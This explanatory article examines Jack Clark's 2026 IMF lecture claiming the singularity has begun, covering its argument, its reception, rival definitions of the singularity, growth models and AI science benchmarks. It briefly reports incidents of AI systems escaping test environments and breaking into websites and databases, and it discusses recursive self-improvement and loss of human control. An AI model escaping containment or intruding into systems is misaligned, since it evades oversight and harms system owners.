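# Jack Clark's 2026 IMF lecture and the claim that "the singularity is here"

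## The lecture and its argument

On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience of economists, bankers and officials in Bangkok that the singularity had begun. He was giving the Per Jacobsson Foundation Lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. He used the term to mean the point at which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up. He argued that science as a whole would accelerate and lead to new industries, and that under some conditions annual US output could reach $44 trillion by 2030, up from a little over $30 trillion when he spoke. He asked governments to prepare by building laboratories, robots and power supplies, and also to pace the development of AI itself.

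### The occasion

The lecture series commemorates Per Jacobsson, the Swedish economist who ran the IMF from 1956 to 1963. Its speakers have mostly come from central banks, finance ministries and universities, so Clark, an executive at a company that sells the technology he discussed, was an unusual choice. Arthur Burns and Paul Volcker, both former chairmen of the US Federal Reserve, gave the lecture in 1979 and 1990. Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the president of Singapore, gave it in 2025, nineteen years after his first. *An Era of Possibility* (Tharman, 2025) opened with the return of economic nationalism and the weakness of multilateral cooperation, which are closer to the series' usual subjects than anything in Clark's speech.

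The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (2025) describes AI governance as already a recurring theme at the 2025 meetings, including in Tharman's lecture. By October 2026, AI was among the central topics. The Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社) reported in *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026) that delegates hoped growth from AI would offset high energy prices. They also feared job losses, countries falling behind, and a stock market crash if the productivity gains failed to arrive. According to the same report, several hundred government and finance officials attended Clark's lecture.

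### The speaker

Clark came to AI as a reporter. He took a degree in English literature and creative writing at the University of East Anglia in 2009, according to Yuan Xinyue's profile *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中AI* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅). He then wrote about data centres and supercomputers for the technology site The Register, and moved to Bloomberg in 2014. There he printed out AI papers and charted progress in different fields, which seemed to him to follow similar exponential curves. In August 2016 he told a colleague that he had quit because AI mattered more than anything else. He joined OpenAI, then less than a year old, and left in December 2020 with the group that later founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

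Clark is Anthropic's head of public benefit and leads the Anthropic Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). He also writes Import AI, a newsletter on AI research that supplied much of the lecture's material. He has called himself a narrator of what is happening in AI, an agent behind it and a translator between communities. The second role gives him a financial stake in the subject. *Forbes* put his fortune at $15.5 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he spoke.

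### Some terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a programming environment or a laboratory robot, and can carry out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. Clark uses "virtual scientists" to mean very large numbers of agents, copies of an AI system that do research under human direction.

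A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with agreed answers or scoring rules, that developers and outside testers use to compare models. A score of 94 percent describes performance on those problems, and its relevance to other work depends on who chose the problems and how.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Real GDP adjusts this total for inflation, so it grows only when output grows. An economy growing at a constant yearly rate g multiplies its output by (1 + g)^n over n years, so it doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. Dividing 70 by the growth rate in percent gives nearly the same answer. Output doubles in 35 years at 2 percent annual growth and in a little over seven years at 10 percent.

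Going from $30 trillion to $44 trillion is a rise of 47 percent, or about 10 percent a year over four years. This estimate is rough, because a proper comparison needs both figures in the same year's prices, but it shows the scale of what Clark was asking central bankers to consider.

### The argument step by step

Clark (2026) published his prepared text in *Import AI 477* two days after the lecture. Its title, "Inside the Event Horizon", refers to the boundary around a black hole past which nothing returns. He starts with software, where he thinks AI systems already outdo the vast majority of the world's engineers, and where Anthropic's own researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. Better coding also made the systems better at breaking into computers. Clark expects this pattern to continue in science and robotics, with the same advance bringing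 both new abilities and new dangers. The steps that follow are in his order, but the numbering has been added here.

1. The singularity has begun, in the sense of progress too fast for people to follow. Clark borrows the idea from the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 described a point past which existing models of the world would no longer serve. How much he is claiming shifts a little as he goes. In the speech he has "convincing evidence that it has now begun", and a few lines later it "is here"; in his note to newsletter readers the world is in its "early stages". (See "What 'singularity' means and what would show that it has begun".)

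2. AI systems now work at the frontier of science. For mathematics Clark cites proposed solutions to long-open problems, among them the Navier–Stokes problem and the Jacobian conjecture; for biology, viruses designed from scratch and drugs already in trials; for robotics, systems that operate laboratory equipment remotely. He adds steep rises in benchmark scores, and a set of unpublished physics problems on which a model found mistakes in the experts' own answers. What impresses him most is that a single frontier model lies behind most of these uses. (See "Whether AI systems now do frontier science".)

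3. Frontier science takes creativity, so the ability will carry over to other fields, and to AI research in particular. This would open the way to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research better still. In the issue of the newsletter before the lecture, Clark had moved his own best guess for when this becomes fully possible from 2028 to 2027. (See "Whether AI is speeding up its own development".)

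4. Ideas have been getting harder to find, and virtual scientists can reverse that. For half a century, Clark says, countries have employed more and more researchers while each unit of research effort yielded less. Training a small cohort of specialists takes 10 or 15 years and millions of dollars, whereas copies of an AI system are available at once, provided there is enough computing capacity. He takes UNESCO's estimate of about 10 million scientists in the world and imagines them directing a billion virtual ones, or ten billion. That works out at a hundred or a thousand for each human scientist. (See "Scarcer ideas and a billion virtual scientists".)

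5. Growth could then be unprecedented. Clark's illustration is a US GDP of $44 trillion by 2030, which he takes from Anthropic's own economic modelling. Expansion on that scale would require new industries and inventions, and these are what he expects autonomous scientific work to supply. (See "The economic model behind the $44 trillion" and "Whether the $44 trillion supports the argument".)

6. Countries should therefore build capacity and also exercise restraint. Capacity means electricity, data centres, robots, scientific instruments and quicker routes from the laboratory to the clinic, since a flood of candidate drugs is of little use if only a handful can go to trial. Restraint means strict human supervision of biological research, "unusual and serious rules" for AI and the companies that build it, and a slower, more deliberate pace of development. (See "Workers and countries that would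 gain or lose" and "Building capacity while slowing AI development".)

Clark's conclusions do not all depend on every step of his argument. Virtual scientists could be worth having even if the third step fails, because a system that solves the problems people set it, but contributes nothing to AI research, would still add a great deal of labour to a chemistry department. The case for laboratories and power supplies would also hold with a far smaller growth figure than Clark's. The case for restraint hardly depends on a growth figure. It depends mainly on the third step, because Clark ties the danger of losing control to AI systems doing AI research, and on the second, because a machine that can do biology can help someone make a weapon.

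That makes the move from the second step to the third the most important in the speech, and it is also the least supported. Clark offers it as "my view" and gives no separate evidence that skill in mathematics or physics turns into skill at improving AI. He left out relevant evidence he had covered in the same earlier issue of the newsletter: the best model beat a group of human experts on a new benchmark of experimental judgement in AI research.

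The fifth step is conditional. In the prepared text, the $44 trillion follows if AI systems can complete a broad range of tasks on their own and if they spread quickly through the economy. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Model Puts U.S. GDP at $44.4 Trillion in Extreme AI Scenario* (2026) gives the exact number as $44.4 trillion and attributes it to the most transformative of three scenarios, the mildest of which ends at $34.1 trillion. Clark mentioned that his colleagues had simulated different versions of the economy, but he gave a figure for only one. Anthropic has not said which scenario it thinks is most likely.

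Clark also does not seem to have firmly expected the condition to be met. Five weeks before the lecture, he told NPR's *A new Anthropic model* (2026) that the technology would improve very fast but that its spread "will likely be more challenging than people think". On that view, the number he chose for Bangkok describes a less likely outcome than slower change.

### Beyond the prepared text

Clark warned readers that the published version of the lecture leaves out some remarks he ad-libbed. His spoken comments on the headline figure, as reported in David Lawder's Reuters story *Anthropic's Clark says AI's impact accelerating quickly* (2026), differ only slightly from the text. He called the number "very outlandish" rather than "outlandish" and added "I know" before defending it in almost the same words.

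The report by 财联社 includes further remarks that are not in the prepared text. Clark conceded that AI was destroying jobs in call centres and customer service, but thought it was adding them in scientific research. He said it was a major unknown how much work AI could create in wholly new industries. He also maintained that AI remained under human control, despite recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their test environments and broken into websites and databases. The agency does not separate the speech from any questions that followed, so he could have made these remarks in either. They still matter to the argument, because the prepared text has almost nothing on employment and its warning about control concerns only the future.

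The lecture calls for rules without naming one, but Clark proposed one in *Bangkok – Per Jacobsson Lecture: Keeping It Human*, an interview on the sidelines of the meetings with Gita Bhatt, editor-in-chief of the IMF's magazine *F&D*. He said companies should have to disclose how they keep their models from being stolen or breaking out, and how they test them for safety. Governments could then write narrower rules based on what they learned. He thought policymakers were most likely to underestimate the effect on prices, since AI construction had already made computers and memory chips more expensive and a boom in robotics and laboratory equipment would add to that.

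Two of his answers are in tension with other things he had said. He told Bhatt that the spread of AI "could be unusually rapid", citing coding as the precedent, which is hard to reconcile with what he had told NPR in September. He also said that as finance minister of a low-income country he would not spend on expensive power plants or data centres, although he argued in the lecture that the best thing governments could have done over the past decade was to build electricity and data centre capacity. He would instead put a little money into measuring the labour market and some into work placements for graduates, and invest the rest in companies along the AI, science and robotics supply chains. Rich and poor countries can reasonably need different advice, but he distinguishes between them this sharply only in the interview.

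### Reception

Clark came closest to an exchange with senior officials the day before the lecture, on a panel with Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, and Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada. Georgieva compared AI to a Formula 1 car that might leave the track and kill spectators, according to the Associated Press report *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (Kurtenbach, 2026). Clark answered that it was worse than that, "Formula 1 at night without maybe brakes in the cars", and that the law regulated his children's toys more closely than the superintelligence he worked on. Macklem compared AI to free trade, which made the world richer on the whole while many manufacturing workers lost their livelihoods, and said there would be a backlash without help for the losers. Clark's hosts therefore already took the risks seriously,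 and his lecture the next day added the claim about timing and the number.

Coverage focused mostly on the forecast for US output and often left out its conditions. Reuters led with an internal Anthropic model "forecasting" that AI could expand US output to $44 trillion. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) repeated the forecast and said output would "nearly double", which is wrong by a wide margin. Cailian Press kept the words "under certain conditions" and got the percentage right, but it defined the singularity as AI developing beyond human control. Clark's definition is about speed, and he treats loss of control as a risk along the way.

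None of these reports quotes an economist or an official responding to the lecture. The most careful one is Elias Mercer's *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026), in the small outlet EconoTimes. Mercer pointed out that the score Clark quoted for Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, came from a model using tools, and that his FrontierMath figure leaves out a separate tier of 43 problems. He concluded that such scores measure performance on particular tests, not scientific discovery or economy-wide gains. He also cited an IMF staff note, published in April 2026 before the lecture, that ties AI's economic effects to how widely firms and countries adopt it, a condition Clark took for granted in his figure.

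A week later Mercer compared the $44 trillion figure with a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and others. In EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), he reported that about 80 percent of each group surveyed expected the world to look little different by the end of 2030. The respondents were not responding to Clark, and the question did not mention GDP.

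## What "singularity" means and what would show that it has begun

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value, such as zero for the function 1/x. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to human history in 1958, in a tribute to John von Neumann. He recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life as people knew it could not continue. Later writers have given the word several different meanings, most of them stronger than what Clark described to the IMF. Whether "the singularity is here" is true therefore depends on the meaning chosen.

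### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described the mechanism that most later accounts rely on. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought the first such machine would more likely than not appear before the end of the twentieth century. The loop is essential to the definition, so a machine that outdoes every living mathematician does not start an intelligence explosion unless it is also good at designing its successors.

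Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, was more concerned with how such machines would affect human foresight. As a mathematician and science fiction writer, he had noticed that writers in his genre could no longer see far past the near future. He used "singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and existing models of the world stop working. He compared it to the rise of humans, who can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than animals, which adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. He expected another such jump, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

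Both passages that Clark read out in Bangkok come from this essay, but he left out a remark that follows soon after them. Vinge thought von Neumann had been speaking of ordinary progress, only faster, while Vinge himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without superhuman intelligence, he wrote, the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Clark uses "singularity" to mean something close to this glut, which Vinge described as the alternative to a singularity.

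The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines the singularity as technological change so rapid and profound that it amounts to "a rupture in the fabric of human history", and he dates it to around 2045. He sees it as the steep part of a very long curve. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of technology provides the tools for building the next, so the rate of progress itself grows exponentially. When one method reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, another takes over. He thought the rate was doubling about every ten years. At that pace, a century would bring nearly 15,000 years' worth of progress at the starting rate. His own figure was 20,000, and he also expected the doubling time to shrink.

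Kurzweil expected growth rates to stay finite and only look vertical to people whose minds had not been enhanced. Five years later, Kurzweil (2006) replied to a critic in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* that the metaphor had always been the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and not the infinite density at its centre. Clark's title uses the same event horizon image.

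### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) distinguished three senses of the word. In a loose sense, it covers any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In a very strict sense, it refers to a point where speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers chose a moderate sense, Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not speed and intelligence go to infinity.

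He then defined three levels. AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. A listener complained on the site of IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that he had refused to define these terms in a talk, but the paper defines all of them. The argument runs:

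1. Barring defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, with the same proviso.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
4. Superintelligence is therefore on its way, unless a defeater intervenes.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, a far more cautious timeline than most enthusiasts give. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

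Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. He argues that the brain appears to be a machine, and that people should eventually be able to emulate a machine. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight ought to manage it faster. The second premise depends on whether the method used to create human-level intelligence is extendible, meaning that people can improve the method to get a more intelligent system. Machine learning is extendible because people can improve the algorithm or train it for longer. Human reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible because doing it better does not produce more intelligent children.

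The third premise needs what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, then after 49 generations the systems are more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first. Chalmers also gives an example of how the thesis could fail, in which the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5. Intelligence then levels off about 21 percent above where it began. Both series begin with the same 10 percent improvement, so the first step of self-improvement is very weak evidence of which one is under way.

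He also shows that the argument doesn't need a single measure of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and a second that rises with it, so that an explosion in the first also raises the second. Whether two abilities rise together is an empirical question, and he thinks scientific ability is more likely to rise in this way than happiness is. When Clark says that creativity in science will carry over to AI research, he asserts a link of this kind.

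### Two kinds of explosive growth

Economists have expressed the idea in terms of growth rates. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish a Type I explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, list two less extreme possibilities alongside these. AI could lower growth, or raise it permanently, as the Industrial Revolution raised world growth from near zero to a little over 2 percent a year.

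The simplest equation of Type II is dA/dt = A², where A is the ideas stock, the accumulated body of productive knowledge. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which equals A itself, so ideas multiply faster the more of them there are. The solution is

A(t) = 1 / (1/A₀ − t),

where A₀ is the starting value. The denominator reaches zero at t = 1/A₀. If A starts at 0.02, so that the ideas stock at first grows by 2 percent a year, this happens in year 50.

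The table compares that path with steady growth of 2 percent and with a Type I path, on which the growth rate starts at 2 percent and doubles every 20 years. Each entry shows the level as a multiple of its starting value, followed by the growth rate at that moment. Growth compounds continuously.

| Year | Steady growth | Growth rate doubles every 20 years (Type I) | dA/dt = A² (Type II) |
|---|---|---|---|
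| 0 | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) | 1.0 (2%) |
| 25 | 1.6 (2%) | 2.2 (4.8%) | 2.0 (4%) |
| 40 | 2.2 (2%) | 5.6 (8%) | 5.0 (10%) |
| 45 | 2.5 (2%) | 8.7 (9.5%) | 10 (20%) |
| 49 | 2.7 (2%) | 13 (11%) | 50 (100%) |
| 50 | 2.7 (2%) | 15 (11%) | no finite value |
| 100 | 7.4 (2%) | 59 million (64%) | – |

The path that ends in infinity is slightly behind the one that never does until about year 43. A statistician in year 30 would see growth of 5 or 6 percent on either path, and could not tell from that which one it was or rule out a third. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a collection of responses to the 1993 essay, pointed out that a "simple resistive term" removes any singularity. With 5A³ subtracted from the equation, for example, growth rises from just under 2 percent to 5 percent, then falls back towards zero as the ideas stock levels off at ten times its original size.

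Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting a Type II event and Kurzweil a Type I event. Their reading of Vinge is doubtful, because he wrote of "an exponential runaway", and an exponential never reaches infinity. Their reading of Kurzweil matches what he says, though perhaps not all of his arithmetic. *Appendix L*, a critique on the historian Michael Bess's website, takes a schedule from Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, in which progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would be infinite by 2028.

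### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), Yale's William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, looked for signs of an approaching singularity in American statistics. He put the threshold at economic growth of more than 20 percent a year.

Computers had become cheaper very rapidly for decades, but an economy also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome in his model depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers replace one input with another as their relative cost changes. If it is above one, cheap information accounts for a growing share of production and growth accelerates. If it is below one, the slow-improving inputs limit growth, and better computers eventually stop mattering. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth became extremely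 fast after about 70 years.

He applied six tests, with data running to 2014 or 2015:

- Whether the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above one. The estimates were too close to one to say.
- Whether productivity growth is rising. It peaked in the 1950s and has been much lower since 1970.
- Whether capital receives a rising share of income. It did, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000.
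- Whether capital is growing ever faster relative to output. The ratio was falling slowly.
- Whether information capital makes up more of the total capital stock. It did.
- Whether bad measurement hides a productivity boom. That should have shown up in the industries that buy computers, and it did not.

The two favourable results were also a long way from the threshold. In the model, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income passes 80 percent, which would happen around 2100 if the trend since 2000 continues.

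Part of this conclusion is out of date because the data end before any of the systems Clark talked about existed. Nordhaus also probably overstates the wait, because he projects a share forward in a straight line when, in his own model, it should rise faster as information capital builds up. In a forum discussion of the version published in 2021, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one reader objected that he relied on a small amount of short-term data and a highly opinionated model of technological change. The tests are still the best attempt to say in advance what an economic singularity would look like in official statistics, and a statistical office could rerun most of them each year.

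### Clark's sense

Clark defines the singularity as AI drastically speeding up science and technology as a whole and making it hard for people to keep up. This is Chalmers's loose sense of the term with AI specified as the cause, and von Neumann would probably have recognised it.

Clark's claim does not require an intelligence explosion. He did not expect full recursive self-improvement until 2027, so even he did not think the singularity had begun in Good's sense. In June, he had written in *Import AI 462* (Clark, 2026) that a "co-creation" loop was already running, in which AI systems speed up the people who build the next ones. He added that the systems did not yet show the "paradigm-changing creativity" that large advances seem to require. He thought they might still produce slightly better versions of themselves without it, and that these improvements could compound slowly.

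Nordhaus's threshold for an economic singularity is growth of 20 percent a year, which would take an economy of $30 trillion to about $62 trillion in four years. The $44 trillion in the lecture, the most dramatic number Clark offered, implies roughly half that growth rate, so it would fall short of the threshold.

Some consequences people associate with the word "singularity" do not follow from this weaker sense. Clark quoted Vinge's description of the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded", but then presented an economic model's forecast for 2030. If that forecast is worth discussing, the world has not passed that point by Vinge's standard.

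One part of Vinge's essay helps Clark's case. Its routes to superhuman intelligence include connections between people and computers so close that the users may count as superhumanly intelligent. Vinge thought this route would be easier than building an intelligent machine from scratch. A chemist who directs a thousand capable AI agents might qualify, but the chemist and agents together would have to drive progress by doing what no group of people could do, not just save the chemist time.

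### What could be seen in 2026

| Sense | What would show that it has begun | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good | An AI system designs a better successor without human researchers, and the successor does the same | AI developers could observe this in their own laboratories; Clark expects it to become possible in 2027 |
| Vinge | Superhuman intelligence drives progress, and forecasts from existing models fail in many fields at once | Partly observable; in Clark's account people still direct the work |
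| Kurzweil | Change becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow | The trends are measurable, but no particular value marks a beginning |
| Chalmers | A system surpasses the most intelligent human, and the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next | The comparison needs several generations of AI-designed systems |
| Type I growth | The growth rate keeps rising for many years | A few years of data cannot exclude an ordinary boom |
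| Type II growth | The growth rate follows a curve with a finite end date | Nothing seen before that date could settle it |
| Nordhaus | Output grows by more than 20 percent a year | Easy to observe, and it has not happened |
| Clark | AI speeds up science as a whole until people struggle to keep up | Observable field by field, and clearest in mathematics |

Anton Korinek's list of the symptoms of an economic take-off fits Clark's claim better than any of the older definitions. Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia who also works with the Anthropic Institute, which Clark leads. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) divided the symptoms into early and later ones. The early symptoms are rapid gains in what AI can do and a flow of money, chips, talent and energy into the industry, large enough to move prices. The later ones are rapid progress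 in sciences other than AI, a fall in the relative value of mental work, robots that can build more robots, and finally rapid growth of the whole economy.

The early symptoms were plain by October 2026, and Clark had pointed to one of them, the rising price of memory chips. He in effect told the IMF that the first of the later symptoms had also appeared. To establish that, he would need evidence about the speed of whole sciences. A list of remarkable results is weaker evidence, because a field can produce a few while the rest of it moves at its old pace. A change is easiest to see in mathematics, since a proof needs no laboratory, clinical trial or factory.

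Another sign would appear in national accounts. In a later revision of their survey, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower the labour share, the fraction of income paid to workers. Nordhaus's third test measures the same shift as a rise in capital's share. A single year's movement would mean little, but if growth rose and the labour share fell steeply over several years, the combination would be hard to explain as an ordinary boom.

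### Two hard cases

Suppose an AI system produces a correct proof that mathematicians need months to understand. Clark mentioned something like this in Bangkok, when he said people were already spending time decoding AI's advances in mathematics. Such a proof shows that a machine has done work at or beyond the limits of human ability, but not that people cannot keep up with progress, because difficult proofs by human beings can also take a long time to understand. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians took about three years to work through the details, but nobody considered that delay evidence of a singularity.

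The backlog would distinguish the two situations. If AI systems produce four major proofs a month and mathematicians can absorb five, the field is keeping up, even if each proof takes half a year to digest. If the systems produce ten, the backlog of results that are known to be true but that no one understands grows by five a month. One could count this backlog, at least roughly. If it grew steadily, mathematics would fit Clark's definition, but that definition is about science and technology as a whole.

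The years from 1900 to 1930 are a harder case. They brought aeroplanes, mass-produced cars, radio, electric light in ordinary homes, relativity and quantum mechanics. Someone born in 1860 could fairly have said it was hard to keep up. Kurzweil claims that there was more advancement in the first twenty years of the twentieth century than in the whole of the nineteenth. In Nordhaus's long series, productivity growth also rose from the late nineteenth century to its peak in the 1950s. Nordhaus's second test, applied in 1930, would have indicated a singularity.

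Clark's definition excludes the early twentieth century only because it requires AI to be the cause. Without that requirement, little separates 2026 from 1926 besides the word "drastically", to which he attaches no number. Vinge's definition excludes the period more convincingly, because people of ordinary intelligence produced all of its inventions. Kurzweil has no need to exclude it, because he sees it as a lower part of the same curve.

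The period also ended when productivity growth fell, and economists returned to models in which growth is roughly constant. People living through the early years of an acceleration cannot tell whether it will continue, and this is as true in 2026 as it was in 1926.

### Whether a gradual process can have a start date

"Early stages" is the more careful of Clark's descriptions, and his later writing is closer to it. A few weeks after the lecture, he called an AI company's proof of a conjecture in quantum theory "an evocative taste of the singularity" in *Import AI 480*, which suggests that the singularity had not yet arrived.

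The difficulty is partly mathematical, because an exponential curve has no starting point and, after rescaling, looks the same from any year. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, objected to Kurzweil on his site The Technium that when something grows exponentially, the moment at which it seems to shoot up will always be "just about now". Kurzweil conceded that the singularity "is not a discrete event", but maintained that a smooth process can still have explosive effects once it is large enough. The internet doubled as quickly when it had 10,000 nodes as when it had 10 million, but the world noticed only in the second case. This is a fair reply, but it only dates when people notice the growth, and people in different trades will notice in different years.

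The only special date on the curve described by dA/dt = A² is its end, so no earlier moment stands out as the beginning. A change of regime does have a beginning, as when growth that has been steady for a century starts to rise. Historians disagree by a few decades about when the Industrial Revolution started, but nobody concludes that it never began. Chalmers treats vagueness similarly. He says that if no sharp line separates systems above human level from those below it, the argument can begin with any system that is above that level and more intelligent than its creator.

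A gradual singularity can begin without starting on a particular day. But Clark's description of 2026 as the "early stages" is partly a forecast. Whether it is right depends on what happens in 2028 and 2030, just as a few warm days in March are the early stages of spring only if the warmth continues. From present evidence, he can say that AI has sped up some parts of science and that he expects this to spread and continue.

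Vinge left less room for early stages. He thought the singularity would probably come faster than any previous technical revolution, perhaps surprising even the researchers responsible, and he imagined the human era ending within a month or two. Before that, he expected machines to take over higher and higher levels of work and radical ideas to become commonplace in months instead of decades, but he considered these slower changes symptoms that the singularity was approaching. Most of what Clark described in Bangkok is of this kind, so in Vinge's terms the singularity was getting closer in 2026 but had not arrived.

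### Faith and marketing

Critics have long said that the word serves as a religion or a sales pitch, and they can point to examples. Vinge ends his essay with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown human comprehension. Kurzweil opens his by promising readers $40 trillion for reading and understanding it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of Kurzweil's forecasts, objects that he presents an exponential trend as a law, and the law as proof that the singularity is inevitable. Predicted dates also have a poor record. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not appear in the twentieth century, and the singularity did not arrive by 2021, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had predicted in 1996 in a forecast he later disowned.

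Clark's stake in Anthropic adds a commercial motive, which is a good reason to check his evidence more carefully but does not show that the evidence is bad. Asking for unusual rules on his own company would be an odd way to promote it, although calling a product too powerful to leave unregulated also praises it.

The idea of a singularity can be stated in a form that can be refuted. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Singularity* (2012) argues that derision of the idea is misplaced because it deserves serious philosophical attention, and points to Chalmers. He sets out his argument in numbered premises, so an opponent has to say which one is false. Chalmers was himself cautious, writing in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades and thought it only somewhat more likely than not by 2100. Nordhaus proposed six statistical tests of the idea, and three counted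 against it.

Clark offered no comparable test. He listed what had convinced him but did not say what would have left him unconvinced or what would change his mind. His definition still allows for one. If by 2030 new medicines and materials are still reaching people at about the rate of the early 2020s, and productivity is growing no faster, then, however good the proofs were, science as a whole did not speed up and the singularity had not begun in 2026.

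## Whether AI systems now do frontier science

For the second step of his argument, Clark only has to show that AI systems can work at the frontier, which means finding out things nobody knew before. This is narrower than his claim about the pace of science as a whole. The exam scores he cites cannot show it directly, because somebody already knows the answer to every exam question. His examples from mathematics and biology can, but how well they do so depends on how much of the work people did.

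### Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam after models began scoring above 90 percent on older tests. Nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions in more than 100 subjects and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The questions are multiple-choice or need a short answer, so a program can mark them. They require graduate-level or very specialised knowledge, and a quick internet search should not answer them.

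Clark compared a top score of 8 percent in January 2025 with 67.7 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026. The later score came from a different set of questions, from a model with tools that the earlier models lacked, or both. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes 3,000 questions. Scale Labs later removed questions that models with a search engine could answer, leaving 2,500. The benchmark's makers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions called HLE-Diamond. Clark did not say where he got his figure, but it rounds to the 68 percent that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Opus 5.5 on HLE-Diamond in October 2026. By Mercer's account, the model also had tools, which the January 2025 models did not have.

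The first score was also low by design, because the makers tried each draft question on the leading models of the time and rejected any that the models could answer. A later model that simply made different mistakes would have scored somewhat higher. Some of the benchmark's own answers are also unreliable. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for biology, estimated in July 2025 that 29 percent of those in chemistry and biology conflicted with published evidence. Even so, the improvement is much too large for these problems to explain, and it has continued. In November, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools.

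FrontierMath is harder to criticise on these grounds. Epoch AI released it in November 2024 with hundreds of original problems. Each has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a script can check and a model is very unlikely to guess. These problems now form Tiers 1 to 3, which range from undergraduate level to that of a young researcher, and the hardest problems are in a separate Tier 4. The rise from 2 to 94 percent that Clark cites is on Tiers 1 to 3. OpenAI, whose models are among those tested, funded all four tiers. Mathematicians already knew the solution to every problem they wrote, so even a perfect score would not produce any new theorems.

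### Fifty physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which Clark saved for last, comes closer to research. Specialists supplied the hardest problems they could think of that related to current research and had unpublished answers that were easy to check but hard to guess. The team collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow and biological physics to quantum field theory and cosmology. They kept problems that AI could already solve, because they wanted a fair sample of difficult calculations, not just ones the models fail at. They also advised contributors to publish any important result instead of submitting it, so none of the 50 is a famous open question.

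Some problems came from the contributor's unpublished research notes. More often, a contributor took a problem from a recent paper and changed it enough that the old answer didn't help in finding the new one. One such problem was to find the Page time of a black hole in four dimensions of spacetime. The Page time is roughly when the black hole's radiation starts to carry information back out. An earlier paper had treated a similar case in five dimensions. A solver had to find that paper, rework its equations and solve them numerically, taking care at the points where they break down. One of the paper's authors needed about a day. The team estimates that before modern AI agents, only a few other experts could have solved the problem, and that they would have taken several days.

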